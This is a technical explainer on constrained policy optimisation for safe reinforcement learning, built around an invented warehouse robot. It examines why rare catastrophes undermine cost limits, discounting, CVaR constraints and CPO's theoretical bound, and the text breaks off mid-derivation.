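# Constrained policy optimisation for safe reinforcement learning, and why rare catastrophes defeat it

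## Learning a task under a limit on risk

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is a method for training a neural network to do a task well while keeping the expected amount of some harm under a limit the designer chooses. Achiam, Held and colleagues presented it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots. CPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Some errors are unacceptable even during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test tasks for such methods, gives the example of a factory robot arm that starts training by flailing at random while people work beside it.

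### Reinforcement learning in brief

An agent (the robot, or the program that steers it) acts in an environment in steps. At each step it observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. In CPO the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters. An episode is one run of the task from start to end.

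Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most of the theory gives later rewards less weight, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The E stands for an average over chance, both in the world and in the policy's choice of actions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory text on the field, gives two reasons for the discount. The intuitive one is that money now is better than money later, and the mathematical one is that without a discount, an infinite sum of rewards may not converge to a finite value. Discounting has a large effect over long episodes. At γ = 0.995, a reward 200 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and a reward 1,000 steps ahead for less than 1%.

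Two more quantities matter for what an algorithm does with its data. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent keeps following its policy. Q(s, a) is the same thing except that the agent first takes action a. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a robot at a junction gets an average return of 10 overall, and 12 if it turns left. Turning left then has an advantage of 2, and an algorithm that estimates this advantage will make left turns at that junction more likely.

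### Adding a cost and a limit

The mathematical model behind all of this is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and transition probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at every step, the cost, and a limit d. The cost return J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs, just as J(π) is for rewards. The problem becomes:

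maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers in the field often use this model. In these terms, a policy is safe if its true cost return is within d. An estimate below d is not enough, because the estimate may be wrong.

J_C is an average, and Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that it treats rare severe trouble as equal to frequent mild trouble. For example, if episodes last 500 steps and each bad step has a cost of 1, with no discount, an average cost return of 10 can mean ten bad steps in every episode or one episode in fifty in which every step is bad. Other forms of constraint treat the worst episodes separately. The objection is weaker when the only cost is a 1 for a catastrophe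 that ends the episode. Each episode can then contain at most one catastrophe, so without a discount J_C is the probability that an episode ends in catastrophe.

### Why a limit and not a penalty

The easy alternative is to subtract the cost from the reward, with a fixed weight λ, and maximise J(π) − λJ_C(π) with any ordinary algorithm. OpenAI illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the best policy. Under a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

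The designer has a rate in mind, but λ is not a rate. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out the right λ from the desired level of safety before training. They add that even a λ that yields a safe final policy does not make the earlier policies safe.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a fixed penalty on a task called Ant-Circle. A simulated four-legged "ant" robot earns reward for running fast around a circle of radius 10, but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip reaching 3 units either side of the centre. The route with the highest reward therefore lies mostly outside the strip. Episodes last 500 steps and the cost limit is 10. The researchers added a learned estimate of the chance of leaving the strip soon to the cost, and used this padded cost for both methods. With a penalty weight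 of 1, the ant learned to collect reward but incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn reward. CPO, which was given the limit instead of a hand-picked weight, brought the padded cost close to 10 while still earning reward.

This is decent evidence that results are sensitive to the penalty weight, and weaker evidence that no weight works. The researchers tried only weights of 1, 5 and 50, so a weight of 2 or 3 might have worked. The practical complaint is that finding it would have taken more training runs. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints in deep learning generally, describes a case where a search over penalty weights took seven full trainings to produce a network with about half of its parameters set to zero, while a constrained method took one. For reinforcement learning, *Constrained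 Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) makes the stronger claim that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the original problem.

Sometimes no weight gives the right solution. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, the task is to choose an angle x between 0° and 90° that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below, say, 0.5. The answer is 30°. Suppose we replace the limit with a penalty and minimise cos x + c·sin x. The best x is 90° for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0° for any c above 1, which keeps sin x much further below the limit than necessary. No value of c gives 30°. The ant's jump between weights 1 and 5 looks similar, but three weights are too few to establish that it had the same cause.

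*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a task with three places. A robot must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much as possible at its base. From the base it must go to one of the two sites; from a site it can stay or return to base. Tossing a fair coin at every choice solves the problem exactly. But for any single fixed reward there is a best policy that involves no coin-tossing, as *ReLOAD* (2023) notes in its discussion of the "scalarization fallacy". A robot following such a policy always leaves the base for the same site, so it fails to spend the required time at the other. A designer could choose weights that make every option equally attractive, which would make the coin toss one of the best policies, but nothing would steer training towards it.

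However, according to *ReLOAD*, a fixed weighting comes close to the right policy when the limit is near the extreme of what is possible, because one term then dominates the others. A limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes is very close to zero, so the argument that no weight will work is probably weaker for catastrophes than for the ant. The better argument for using a constraint to prevent catastrophes is accountability, which Ramirez and colleagues also make. "At most one in 10,000" is a claim that can be true or false, and anyone who loosens it has visibly changed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight from 3,000 to 2,000 also loosens the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues still think a penalty may well be more suitable for a soft preference or for one goal among several.

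### Safe throughout training, or safe at the end

A method can aim to keep every policy during training within the limit, or only the final policy, and papers often don't distinguish these aims. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) calls the first safe exploration and the second safe convergence. If the robot learns in a simulator, its crashes hurt nobody, so only the final policy needs to be safe. Every intermediate policy also needs to be safe if the robot learns on a real factory floor, because it is working near people throughout training.

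CPO is an attempt at safe exploration. Achiam and colleagues claim that it nearly satisfies the limit at each update. They contrast it with a Lagrangian method, which adds the cost to the objective with a weight that rises while the limit is broken and falls while it is kept. On Ant-Circle, the Lagrangian method roughly kept the limit for some 350 rounds of training. Then the ant learned to run, and its costs rose too fast for the weight to keep them within the limit until the weight caught up. The method usually reached a policy within the limit eventually, which is enough for safe convergence but not for safe exploration.

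The comparison did not hold up everywhere. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, later tested both kinds of method on a larger set of tasks and were surprised to find that CPO did poorly next to Lagrangian methods. They also recommend measuring the final policy and the training process separately, since a final policy can have a low cost even if training incurred a very high one. They report the return and cost of the final policy, and for training they report the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps.

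### Changing the policy a little at a time

CPO changes the policy in small steps, which is meant to keep it within the limit during training. It collects a batch of data with the current policy, uses the batch to compute one update of the network's parameters, and repeats. Because the data come from the current policy, they are a good guide only to policies that behave much like it. The algorithm therefore needs a measure of how differently two policies behave.

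That measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new set of action probabilities p and an old set q, it is the sum over all actions of p × ln(p/q). It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose that a robot nears a blind corner and its current policy slows down with probability 0.50 and keeps its speed with probability 0.50. A new policy slows down with probability 0.57 and keeps its speed with probability 0.43. The divergence is

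0.57 × ln(0.57/0.50) + 0.43 × ln(0.43/0.50) ≈ 0.0098

If the new policy slowed down with probability 0.60, the figure would be about 0.020, twice as large even though the shift is only three percentage points larger.

The trust region is the set of all policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most δ, the step size. With δ = 0.01, the shift from 0.50 to 0.57 just fits if the policy changes by that much in every state. The average is over the states that the current policy visits, so behaviour in a rarely visited state can change much more. At each update, CPO searches the trust region for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost return is within the limit.

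### A warehouse robot

In an invented example, a robot earns reward for delivering goods around a warehouse where people also work. The catastrophe is that it runs somebody over.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of an episode | 1,000 steps |
| Catastrophe | cost of 1, and the episode ends |
| Tolerated probability of a catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 episodes |
| Batch for one update | 50,000 steps, or 50 full episodes |
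| Discount factor γ | 0.995 |
| Step size δ | 0.01 |

The last three values match settings that Achiam and colleagues used. They kept the same discount and step size in all their experiments, and a batch of 50,000 steps in three of the five tasks. One of those three, in which a simulated humanoid runs the circle, also had episodes of 1,000 steps. (Ant-Circle had batches of 100,000 steps.)

The warehouse tolerance is a thousand times tighter than any limit in their work. Their strictest limit was 0.1, in a task where a simple robot gathers apples and avoids bombs, and that allows about one bomb in every ten episodes. A warehouse robot that runs somebody down at exactly the tolerated rate will do so once in 200 batches on average.

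CPO uses the costs in its latest batch to work out how to keep costs within the limit. In the warehouse, nearly every batch contains no costs, so CPO rarely has the data it needs to do this.

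## Choosing the cost, the limit and the first safe policy

Before training starts, someone has to decide what counts as a cost, how much of it to allow, and which policy the robot will begin with. CPO does not make these choices, but its results depend heavily on them.

### A catastrophe or a warning sign

The warehouse example attaches the cost to the catastrophe itself, so the cost measures exactly what the designer wants to limit. But the catastrophe is too rare to learn from, so designers usually attach the cost to a more frequent event that tends to come before it, such as getting too close to a person.

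Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, used a cost of this kind to train simulated robots to get past hazards to a goal. The cost is near 0 far from the nearest hazard, is 0.5 at its edge, and approaches 1 well inside it. A robot that passes close to a hazard without touching it still incurs some cost, so even episodes without an accident contain information about risk.

Suppose the warehouse designer counts a near miss whenever the moving robot comes within a metre of a person, and that one near miss in 1,000 ends with the robot running that person over. The tolerance of one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes then corresponds to 0.1 near misses per episode, or five in a batch of 50 episodes, which gives CPO some data to learn from.

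The weak point is the figure of 1 in 1,000, which somebody has to estimate and which has to stay accurate as the policy changes. CPO reduces near misses in whatever way loses the least reward, which may make the remaining ones more dangerous. If the robot learns to keep clear of people in open aisles but takes blind corners faster, near misses might fall from 0.2 per episode to 0.1 while the share that end in catastrophe rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The measured cost would then meet the limit, even though the probability of a catastrophe per episode had risen from 2 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000.

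Some catastrophes happen without the warning sign. A robot that knocks a shelf onto someone in the next aisle may never have been within a metre of them. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, describe "potentially unsafe" states, which look harmless but from which no action is certain to avoid danger. A loaded robot going fast on a wet floor may already be in such a state four metres from a person, where a cost based on a one-metre distance is still zero. Closeness can also be a false alarm. A robot that hands parcels to workers has to come close to them, so a cost on closeness discourages work that it does safely.

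A CMDP can have several costs, so the designer can keep the catastrophe as one cost, with the limit that matters, and add near misses as a second cost to give CPO data to work with. This seems sensible, although Achiam and colleagues tested CPO only with a single constraint.

### Letting the algorithm learn the warning sign

Achiam and colleagues also had CPO learn a warning sign of its own, a technique they call cost shaping. This is where the padded cost in the Ant-Circle comparison came from. At each step the algorithm uses

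C⁺ = C + wΔ

where C is the original cost, w is a weight and Δ is the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next T steps. A small neural network makes the estimate, and the algorithm trains it a little further after every batch. T was 5 steps in the simplest of the tasks with shaping and 20 in the others. The weight was 1 in all of them but one, where it was 0.01.

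Since Δ is never negative, a policy that keeps the padded cost within d also keeps the true cost within d. The padding is therefore a safety margin against the approximations in CPO's updates. It also spreads a sudden cost over the steps that lead up to it.

Achiam and colleagues trained CPO with and without shaping and compared the true costs. Shaping generally kept the true cost closer to what the limit required, and they judged that it made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation error. But in these tasks CPO came close to satisfying the limit even without shaping.

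In the warehouse, shaping would change the scale of the cost. A perfect predictor with T = 20 and w = 1 would flag the 20 steps before each catastrophe, adding about 20p to the undiscounted cost return, where p is the probability of a catastrophe. The total would be about 21p. If the designer leaves the limit at 0.0001, p has to be below about 1 in 210,000, which is far stricter than intended.

The predictor's training data is a worse problem. The ant kept running out of its strip, so its predictor had plenty of examples of what leads to an unsafe state. In the warehouse, one catastrophe provides 20 such examples, but at the tolerated rate a catastrophe happens only once in 10 million steps on average. Until the first one, every example in the data is labelled "no", so the network will predict something close to zero everywhere, and the padded cost will be practically the same as the original.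 A designer who wants the benefit of shaping would do better to train the predictor on near misses, despite their faults.

### What a discounted limit permits

With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, it seems natural to set d = 0.0001. At a discount factor of 0.995 this is wrong by a factor of about five. A catastrophe at step t adds only 0.995ᵗ to the discounted cost. One at step 500 counts as 0.08, and one at the end of the episode as less than 0.007. If a catastrophe is equally likely at any of the 1,000 steps, its average weight is

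(1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) / (1,000 × 0.005) ≈ 0.2

A policy that has a catastrophe in 5 of 10,000 episodes therefore has a discounted cost return of about 0.0001, which is within CPO's cost limit.

Dividing d by five corrects this only if catastrophes are spread evenly over the episode, and nothing in the method ensures that. A policy might take all its risks at the end, for instance by rushing the last delivery. It could then run somebody over in about 30 of 10,000 episodes and still meet the lowered limit of 0.00002. To be safe for any timing, the limit would have to be about 0.0000007, which would hold a policy with evenly spread catastrophes to about a thirtieth of the tolerated rate.

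Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* that most benchmarks limit undiscounted costs over finite episodes, while CPO and its relatives estimate discounted costs over an infinite future. They tested the standard estimate on a simple task where an agent moves along a line and the cost depends on its position. In some cases the error was larger than the change in cost being estimated. Their alternative avoids discounting, but it needs a simulator or learned model that can supply gradients of the physics.

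A simpler remedy is to give costs their own discount factor. If that factor is 0.9999 and the one for rewards stays at 0.995, a catastrophe at the last step has a weight of 0.90 and the average weight is 0.95, so d = 0.0001 is close to an undiscounted limit of 0.0001. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, leave costs undiscounted in their tests, which is possible because the episodes end. The theoretical drawback, as they note, is that the guarantee on each update loosens without bound as the discount factor for costs approaches 1.

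### The average, a quantile or the worst share

So far the limit has applied to the expected cost. A designer who worries about bad episodes can instead limit the value at risk (VaR) or the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The 95% VaR is the 95th percentile of episode cost, so 95% of episodes cost no more than this. The CVaR is the average cost of the worst share of episodes, for example the worst 5%.

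The table compares these measures for three policies, without discounting. The first two are the 500-step policies used earlier to illustrate the objection to averages, and the third is the warehouse robot's policy at p = 0.0001.

| Measure | Ten bad steps every time | One wholly bad episode in 50 | Warehouse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 70 | 0.01 |
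| 95% quantile | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 10 | 200 | 0.002 |

CVaR correctly separates the first two policies, but the 95% quantile ranks them in the wrong order because the disastrous episodes are only 2% of the total and all lie beyond the quantile.

For the warehouse, the 95% quantile is 0 at any p below 5%, so a robot that runs somebody over in one episode in 25 would satisfy a limit on it. Requiring the 99.99% quantile to be 0 is the same as requiring p to be at most 0.0001, which was the original limit. CVaR at the 95% level is the mean of the worst 5% of episodes, or p/0.05, so limiting it to 0.002 also limits p to 0.0001. When an episode's cost can only be 0 or 1, switching to either measure adds no protection beyond a limit on p.

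CVaR also uses data poorly. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, attribute this to its focus on the tail, which leaves many sampled episodes unused. In a batch of 50, the worst 5% is two or three episodes. They add a quantile term that uses all the data, but this is unlikely to help much with a binary catastrophe, since nearly all the additional episodes contain no catastrophe.

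These measures are more useful when costs are graded, and two methods have built them into updates like CPO's. Kim and Oh's TRC limits CVaR. It assumes that an episode's discounted cost follows a normal distribution, which avoids having to estimate the tail directly. Under that assumption, the mean cost of the worst 12.5% of episodes, the share they used, is about 1.65 standard deviations above the overall mean. TRC trains one network to estimate the expected cost and another the expected squared cost, and calculates the standard deviation from the two. It then looks for the best policy in the trust region that keeps the CVaR within its limit.

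Kim and Oh tested TRC on three simulated robots that had to reach goals among eight hazard areas. TRC's robots were inside a hazard in 0.2% to 0.4% of steps, against 1.1% to 2.1% for CPO. The CVaR of this figure was 1.6% to 1.9% for TRC, under a limit of 2.5%, and 4.1% to 5.8% for CPO. Kim and Oh calculated these CVaR values with the same bell-curve formula, so the claim that TRC met its limit depends on the bell-curve assumption. The percentages of steps inside a hazard don't depend on it, and they also favour TRC. CPO had a limit on the mean rather than on CVaR, and Kim and Oh reported the best of three settings of that limit.

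For a test on a real robot, they trained separate policies in a simulation of the Jackal and then ran each one on the real Jackal for ten episodes. CPO hit an obstacle in four of its ten episodes, which is clearly bad. TRC hit none, which is encouraging but proves little, because a policy that crashes in 10% of episodes has a 35% chance of getting through ten without a crash.

The distribution of a cost that is always 0 or 1 is very far from a bell curve. For the warehouse at p = 0.0001, the bell-curve formula gives a mean of about 0.021 for the worst 5%, ten times the true value, which would make training too cautious. In other cases, the bell curve underestimates the risk. In one task that Tangri and Calliess studied, a bell curve with the observed mean and standard deviation would put the probability of exceeding the cost threshold at around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about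 2 in 1,000.

Tangri and Calliess do without the bell curve. They named their method VaR-CPO at first and Canary in a later version of the paper. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, or the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. If the cost of an episode has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for any level ℓ above the mean and any distribution whatever,

P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

Canary requires the right-hand side to be no larger than the tolerated probability ε. The threshold ℓ therefore has to lie seven standard deviations above the mean for ε = 0.02 and a hundred for ε = 0.0001, whereas about 2 and 3.7 would be enough for a normal distribution. The policy also receives the running total of cost as an input, because the right action depends on how much of the allowance is left.

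The main tests allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed a cost threshold. The three tasks were making an ant run without using too much energy, driving to goals past hazards, and crossing a frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. Each method had 30 training runs on each task. The table shows the share of episodes over the threshold in the second half of training, with the reward in brackets. CVaR-CPO is a version of CPO with a CVaR limit.

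| Task | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.0% (203) | 3.8% (123) | 0.2% (81) |
| Driving | 6.0% (12.1) | 1.5% (6.4) | 1.1% (4.0) |
| Frozen lake | 4.1% (0.96) | 2.0% (0.93) | 1.6% (0.67) |

Canary kept to the 2% limit in all of its runs on the ant and in 87% of its runs on each of the other tasks. Doing so reduced its reward to 40% of CPO's on the ant and a third of CPO's on driving. These later figures are more believable than the first version of the paper, which claimed zero violations during training in feasible environments.

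For the results in the CPO column, Tangri and Calliess gave CPO the same goal by replacing the graded cost with a binary one, which was 1 if the episode went over the threshold and 0 if not. CPO then exceeded its 2% limit on every task, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It stayed within the limit in none of the runs on two tasks and in 7% of the runs on the third. So CPO was already having difficulty with the binary cost at a rate 200 times the warehouse tolerance.

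Canary does better because it uses the original graded costs. The ant spends energy at every step, so every episode shows how close the policy is to the threshold, including the episodes that stay under it. Tangri and Calliess are explicit that the method is stable only when costs are dense, by which they mean that the share of episodes with any cost at all is larger than ε. A binary catastrophe at the tolerated rate doesn't meet this condition. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), and with ℓ = 1 Cantelli's bound becomes

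p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²) = p

So the constraint is once again that p must not exceed ε.

In practice p is unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate these quantities from a batch. If the batch contains no catastrophe, every episode has a cost of 0, so the sample mean and variance are both 0. The CVaR formula then gives 0 + 1.65 × 0 = 0 and Cantelli's bound gives 0/(0 + 1) = 0, whether the true p is zero or one in a hundred.

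### A limit on every state

Xiong and colleagues study a stricter approach, which requires every state in every episode to be safe. They object that a limit on the total lets many harmless steps offset one very dangerous step, so they count the excess at each step separately.

Xiong and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the states it estimates to be unsafe. It marks those states, then marks every state from which each available action has some chance of leading to a marked state, and repeats this for each earlier step of the episode. In the remaining states, the agent may use only actions that cannot lead to a marked one. The algorithm initially treats every action as safe and corrects this as it observes where actions lead, so it discovers dangers by encountering them. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no prior knowledge of safe actions cannot avoid all violations.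 They prove that the total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps produce about ten times the violation. The proof covers problems with a finite number of states, and its bounds grow with that number, so it is far from covering a neural network that acts on sensor readings.

Requiring zero probability of catastrophe may be too strict for the warehouse. If there is any chance that a person steps in front of the robot too late for it to brake, this requirement rules out every policy that drives the robot among people. The networks that Achiam and colleagues used for CPO pose another problem, because they draw actions from a bell curve, which gives every possible action, including dangerous ones, some probability in every state. Such a policy can make a catastrophe very unlikely, but cannot reduce the probability to zero while a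 dangerous action is available.

### Starting from a safe policy

CPO's theory assumes that the first policy is within the limit. Achiam and colleagues show that an idealised form of the update can then always find another policy within the limit. If the first policy is unsafe, its trust region may contain no safe policy. In that case CPO ignores reward and updates the policy only to reduce cost, which they call recovery.

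This assumption is easy to overlook in simulation, where an untrained robot may be safe because it can't move well. The ant trained with the Lagrangian method roughly kept to its limit while it couldn't run, presumably because it rarely left the strip. A heavy warehouse robot moving randomly among people would not be safe.

A better first policy can come from a cautious hand-written controller, which might drive at walking pace and stop whenever anything comes within three metres. CPO needs a neural network, so the designer would train one to copy the controller's actions. The copy may be less safe than the original. With 1,000 steps in an episode, a copy that makes a fatal mistake more than once in 10 million steps exceeds the tolerance. Copying human drivers raises the same problem, and good drivers also provide few examples of what to do once something has started to go wrong.

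The first safe policy can also come from a simulator. Kim and Oh found it hard to train their simulated walking robot on the full task directly, so they first trained a low-level controller to walk to a given point with no obstacles around. They then trained a safe policy only to choose the points. They trained their Jackal robot entirely in simulation, with no further learning in the real room. Simulation lets a robot go through the dangerous part of training without hurting anyone, provided the simulator resembles the warehouse in the respects that matter.

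Theoretical work often assumes a safe starting point. According to Xiong and colleagues, earlier papers assumed that the agent either knows a safe action in every state or starts with a safe baseline policy.

An unsafe start can do lasting damage to what the robot learns. Kim and Oh compared TRC with WCSAC, a Lagrangian method that also limits CVaR. On the Jackal robot, WCSAC hit nothing, but its average reward was −0.6, against 12.5 for TRC. Kim and Oh attribute this to the many violations early in training, which drive the penalty weight up quickly and make the policy far too cautious. On the two simplest tasks, Achiam and colleagues set the penalty weight of their Lagrangian method very high from the beginning, at 1,000. This kept costs within the limit but could substantially reduce the reward.

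With a binary cost, CPO may not detect that the first policy is unsafe. If that policy has a catastrophe in 1% of its episodes, a hundred times the tolerance, about 60% of batches of 50 episodes will still contain none, so they would not trigger recovery. The designer has to test the first policy separately, over far more episodes than one batch holds.

The safest first policy keeps the robot still, but CPO can learn very little from it. The robot delivers nothing and has no near misses, so the first batch contains no information about which movements are dangerous when CPO begins to change the policy. A slow policy that already works among people is slightly riskier at first, but its near misses happen at low speed and provide some of that information.

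## Making one update and knowing what it guarantees

Suppose the designer has thoroughly tested a slow policy that already works among people. CPO now has to change that policy so that the robot delivers more. Nobody knows the true cost return of a new policy until the robot has run it, and running it could hurt someone. CPO therefore searches only its trust region, where a new policy should have almost the same cost return as the current one, and the robot should mostly meet situations already in the batch.

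### Judging a new policy from old data

Reweighting episodes recorded under one policy gives an exact way to evaluate another. In the blind-corner example, the probability of slowing down rises from 0.50 to 0.57, so each recorded decision to slow down is 0.57/0.50 = 1.14 times as likely under the new policy, and each decision to keep going at the same speed is 0.86 times as likely. An episode's weight in the new policy's average is the product of these ratios over all its decisions. But if the policy changed this much at each of an episode's 1,000 decisions, the weights would average 1 with a standard deviation of about 16,000, and a batch of 50 episodes would be useless for estimating the new policy's average.

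CPO avoids the long product by using one ratio at a time. It first estimates the cost advantage A_C of each recorded action (its advantage, with costs in place of rewards). Suppose that keeping speed at the corner has a cost advantage of 0.02 and slowing down has one of −0.02. The old policy does each half the time, so its average is zero. The new policy's average is

0.57 × (−0.02) + 0.43 × 0.02 = −0.0028

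CPO averages this quantity over the states in the batch and divides by 1 − γ, which turns a per-step average into a discounted total per episode. The result is the surrogate for the change in cost return.

The surrogate's weakness is that it takes the states from the old policy. Suppose the robot enters a busy aisle in 1% of episodes. Once inside, it drives fast 10% of the time, and 1% of those fast runs end in catastrophe, which makes 1 catastrophe in 100,000 episodes. A new policy enters the aisle in 2% of episodes and drives fast there 20% of the time, which makes 4 in 100,000. Leaving the discount aside, the surrogate predicts only 3. To the original 1, it adds 1 for the extra visits at the old rate of fast driving, and 1 for the extra fast driving at the old number of visits. It misses the extra fast driving on the extra visits, which accounts for the fourth.

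This missing part is a product of two changes, so when the changes are small it is much smaller than the rest. This is the mathematical reason for keeping the new policy close to the old one. In this example, however, the trust region does not keep the changes small. If each of the two choices comes up at one step in 1,000, the average KL divergence between the policies is about 0.000004, far below δ = 0.01, yet the risk quadruples.

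### The bound, step by step

Achiam and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong the surrogate can be. Write π for the current policy and π′ for the new one. Let ρ(s) be the share of time that π spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and let ρ′(s) be the same for π′. The starting point is an exact identity:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) ], with s from ρ′ and a from π′

We can see why it holds by following one path of the new policy. The cost advantage of an action is, on average, its immediate cost plus γ times the old policy's expected cost from the next state, minus the old policy's expected cost from the present state. When we sum the discounted advantages along the path, each expected cost is added once and subtracted once, except the starting state's, which is only subtracted. The sum is therefore the new policy's total discounted cost minus the old policy's expected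 cost from the start.

The identity needs ρ′, but there are no data from the new policy. The second step therefore replaces ρ′ with ρ and bounds the resulting error. Averaging A_C over the new policy's actions in a state gives the extra cost of following the new policy for one action and the old one afterwards. Let ε_C be the largest absolute value of this average in any state. The error inside the expectation is then at most ε_C times the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between ρ′ and ρ.

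How far apart can ρ′ and ρ be? That depends on how differently the policies act, for which Achiam and colleagues use the total variation:

D_TV(s) = ½ × the sum over actions of |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|

At the blind corner it is 0.07. It can be read as the smallest possible chance that the two policies choose different actions there. Once they have done so, their paths may never meet again, and at γ = 0.995 the discounted number of remaining steps is up to 200. The total difference between ρ′ and ρ is therefore at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of D_TV over the old policy's states. Putting the steps together gives the paper's Corollary 2:

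J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) + 2γε_C/(1 − γ) × D_TV(s) ], with s from ρ and a from π′

The first term in the brackets is the surrogate, and the second is an allowance for error. This bound uses the average divergence across states, which a trust region controls, whereas earlier bounds of this kind used the largest divergence in any state.

The last step converts total variation into KL divergence by Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2). At the blind corner this loses almost nothing, since √(0.0098/2) is 0.07. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so inside the trust region the average of D_TV is at most √(δ/2). If the surrogate meets the limit d, the new policy π_new satisfies Proposition 2:

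J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

### What the guarantee is worth

At the settings that Achiam and colleagues used, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, and with ε_C = 1, the permitted excess over the limit is

0.141 × 0.995 / 0.000025 ≈ 5,600

An episode ends with its first catastrophe, so no warehouse policy can have a cost return above 1. At these settings, even a policy that runs somebody over in every episode therefore satisfies the guarantee.

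ε_C = 1 is the worst case, and the true value may be smaller. It would have to be below about 1 in 5,600 before the bound excluded anything. Consider a robot heading straight for a person, in a state where braking always prevents the accident and failing to brake causes one half the time. If the old policy brakes with probability 0.99 there and the new one with probability 0.90, the average cost advantage is already 0.045 and the permitted excess is about 250. Nor can a designer read ε_C off a batch. It is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never been in.

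Much of the looseness comes from the step that compares ρ′ with ρ. At these settings, that step bounds their total difference by 28, although two distributions can differ by at most 2. Using 2 instead would lower the excess from 5,600 to 400, which is still far above 1. The remaining factor of 400 comes from counting the worst state's error at every step of a long episode.

A longer horizon increases the permitted excess, which reaches about 14 million if costs have their own discount factor of 0.9999, as suggested earlier. The excess shrinks only with the square root of δ, so a useful guarantee would need a step size far too small for ordinary training.

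The bound is also uninformative when costs are frequent and mild. An Ant-Circle episode can cost at most 500, so allowing an excess of 5,600 rules nothing out. The evidence that CPO stays near its limit on such tasks is experimental. The theory does give reasons to expect the surrogate to be accurate for small enough steps and to measure those steps by average divergence.

### The guaranteed update and the practical one

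A version of the update does exist that keeps to the limit in theory. It adds the error allowance to the estimated cost, so that a new policy π′ has to satisfy

J_C(π) + surrogate change in cost + β√D ≤ d

where D is the average KL divergence between π′ and π, and β is √2 γε_C/(1 − γ)². The objective has a similar deduction, so that reward cannot fall either. If the current policy is safe, leaving it unchanged meets the condition, and the update always has a solution.

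At γ = 0.995 and ε_C = 1, β is about 56,000. Achiam and colleagues expected such steep penalties to make the steps very small, so they did not build this version. CPO drops the deduction and the allowance, and relies on the trust region instead:

maximise the surrogate for reward, subject to

J_C(π) + surrogate change in cost ≤ d

D ≤ δ

Proposition 2 applies only to an exact solution of this problem, which may not exist if the current policy is over the limit. It also assumes that the averages in the problem are the true ones. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's bounds to another kind of constraint, notes that both sets of bounds leave out the error from estimating advantages and cost returns from data. CPO's guarantee that each update nearly satisfies the constraint therefore holds for an idealised problem, which the algorithm that trains the network only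 approximates.

### From a batch to a step

The robot runs the current policy for one batch and records the state, action, reward and cost at each step. From these data CPO estimates four things:

- g, the gradient of the reward surrogate, a list of numbers showing how fast estimated reward changes with each parameter of the network
- b, the same for estimated cost
- c = J_C(π) − d, which is negative while the policy has slack and positive once it is over the limit
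- H, a matrix that describes how fast the KL divergence grows as the parameters change

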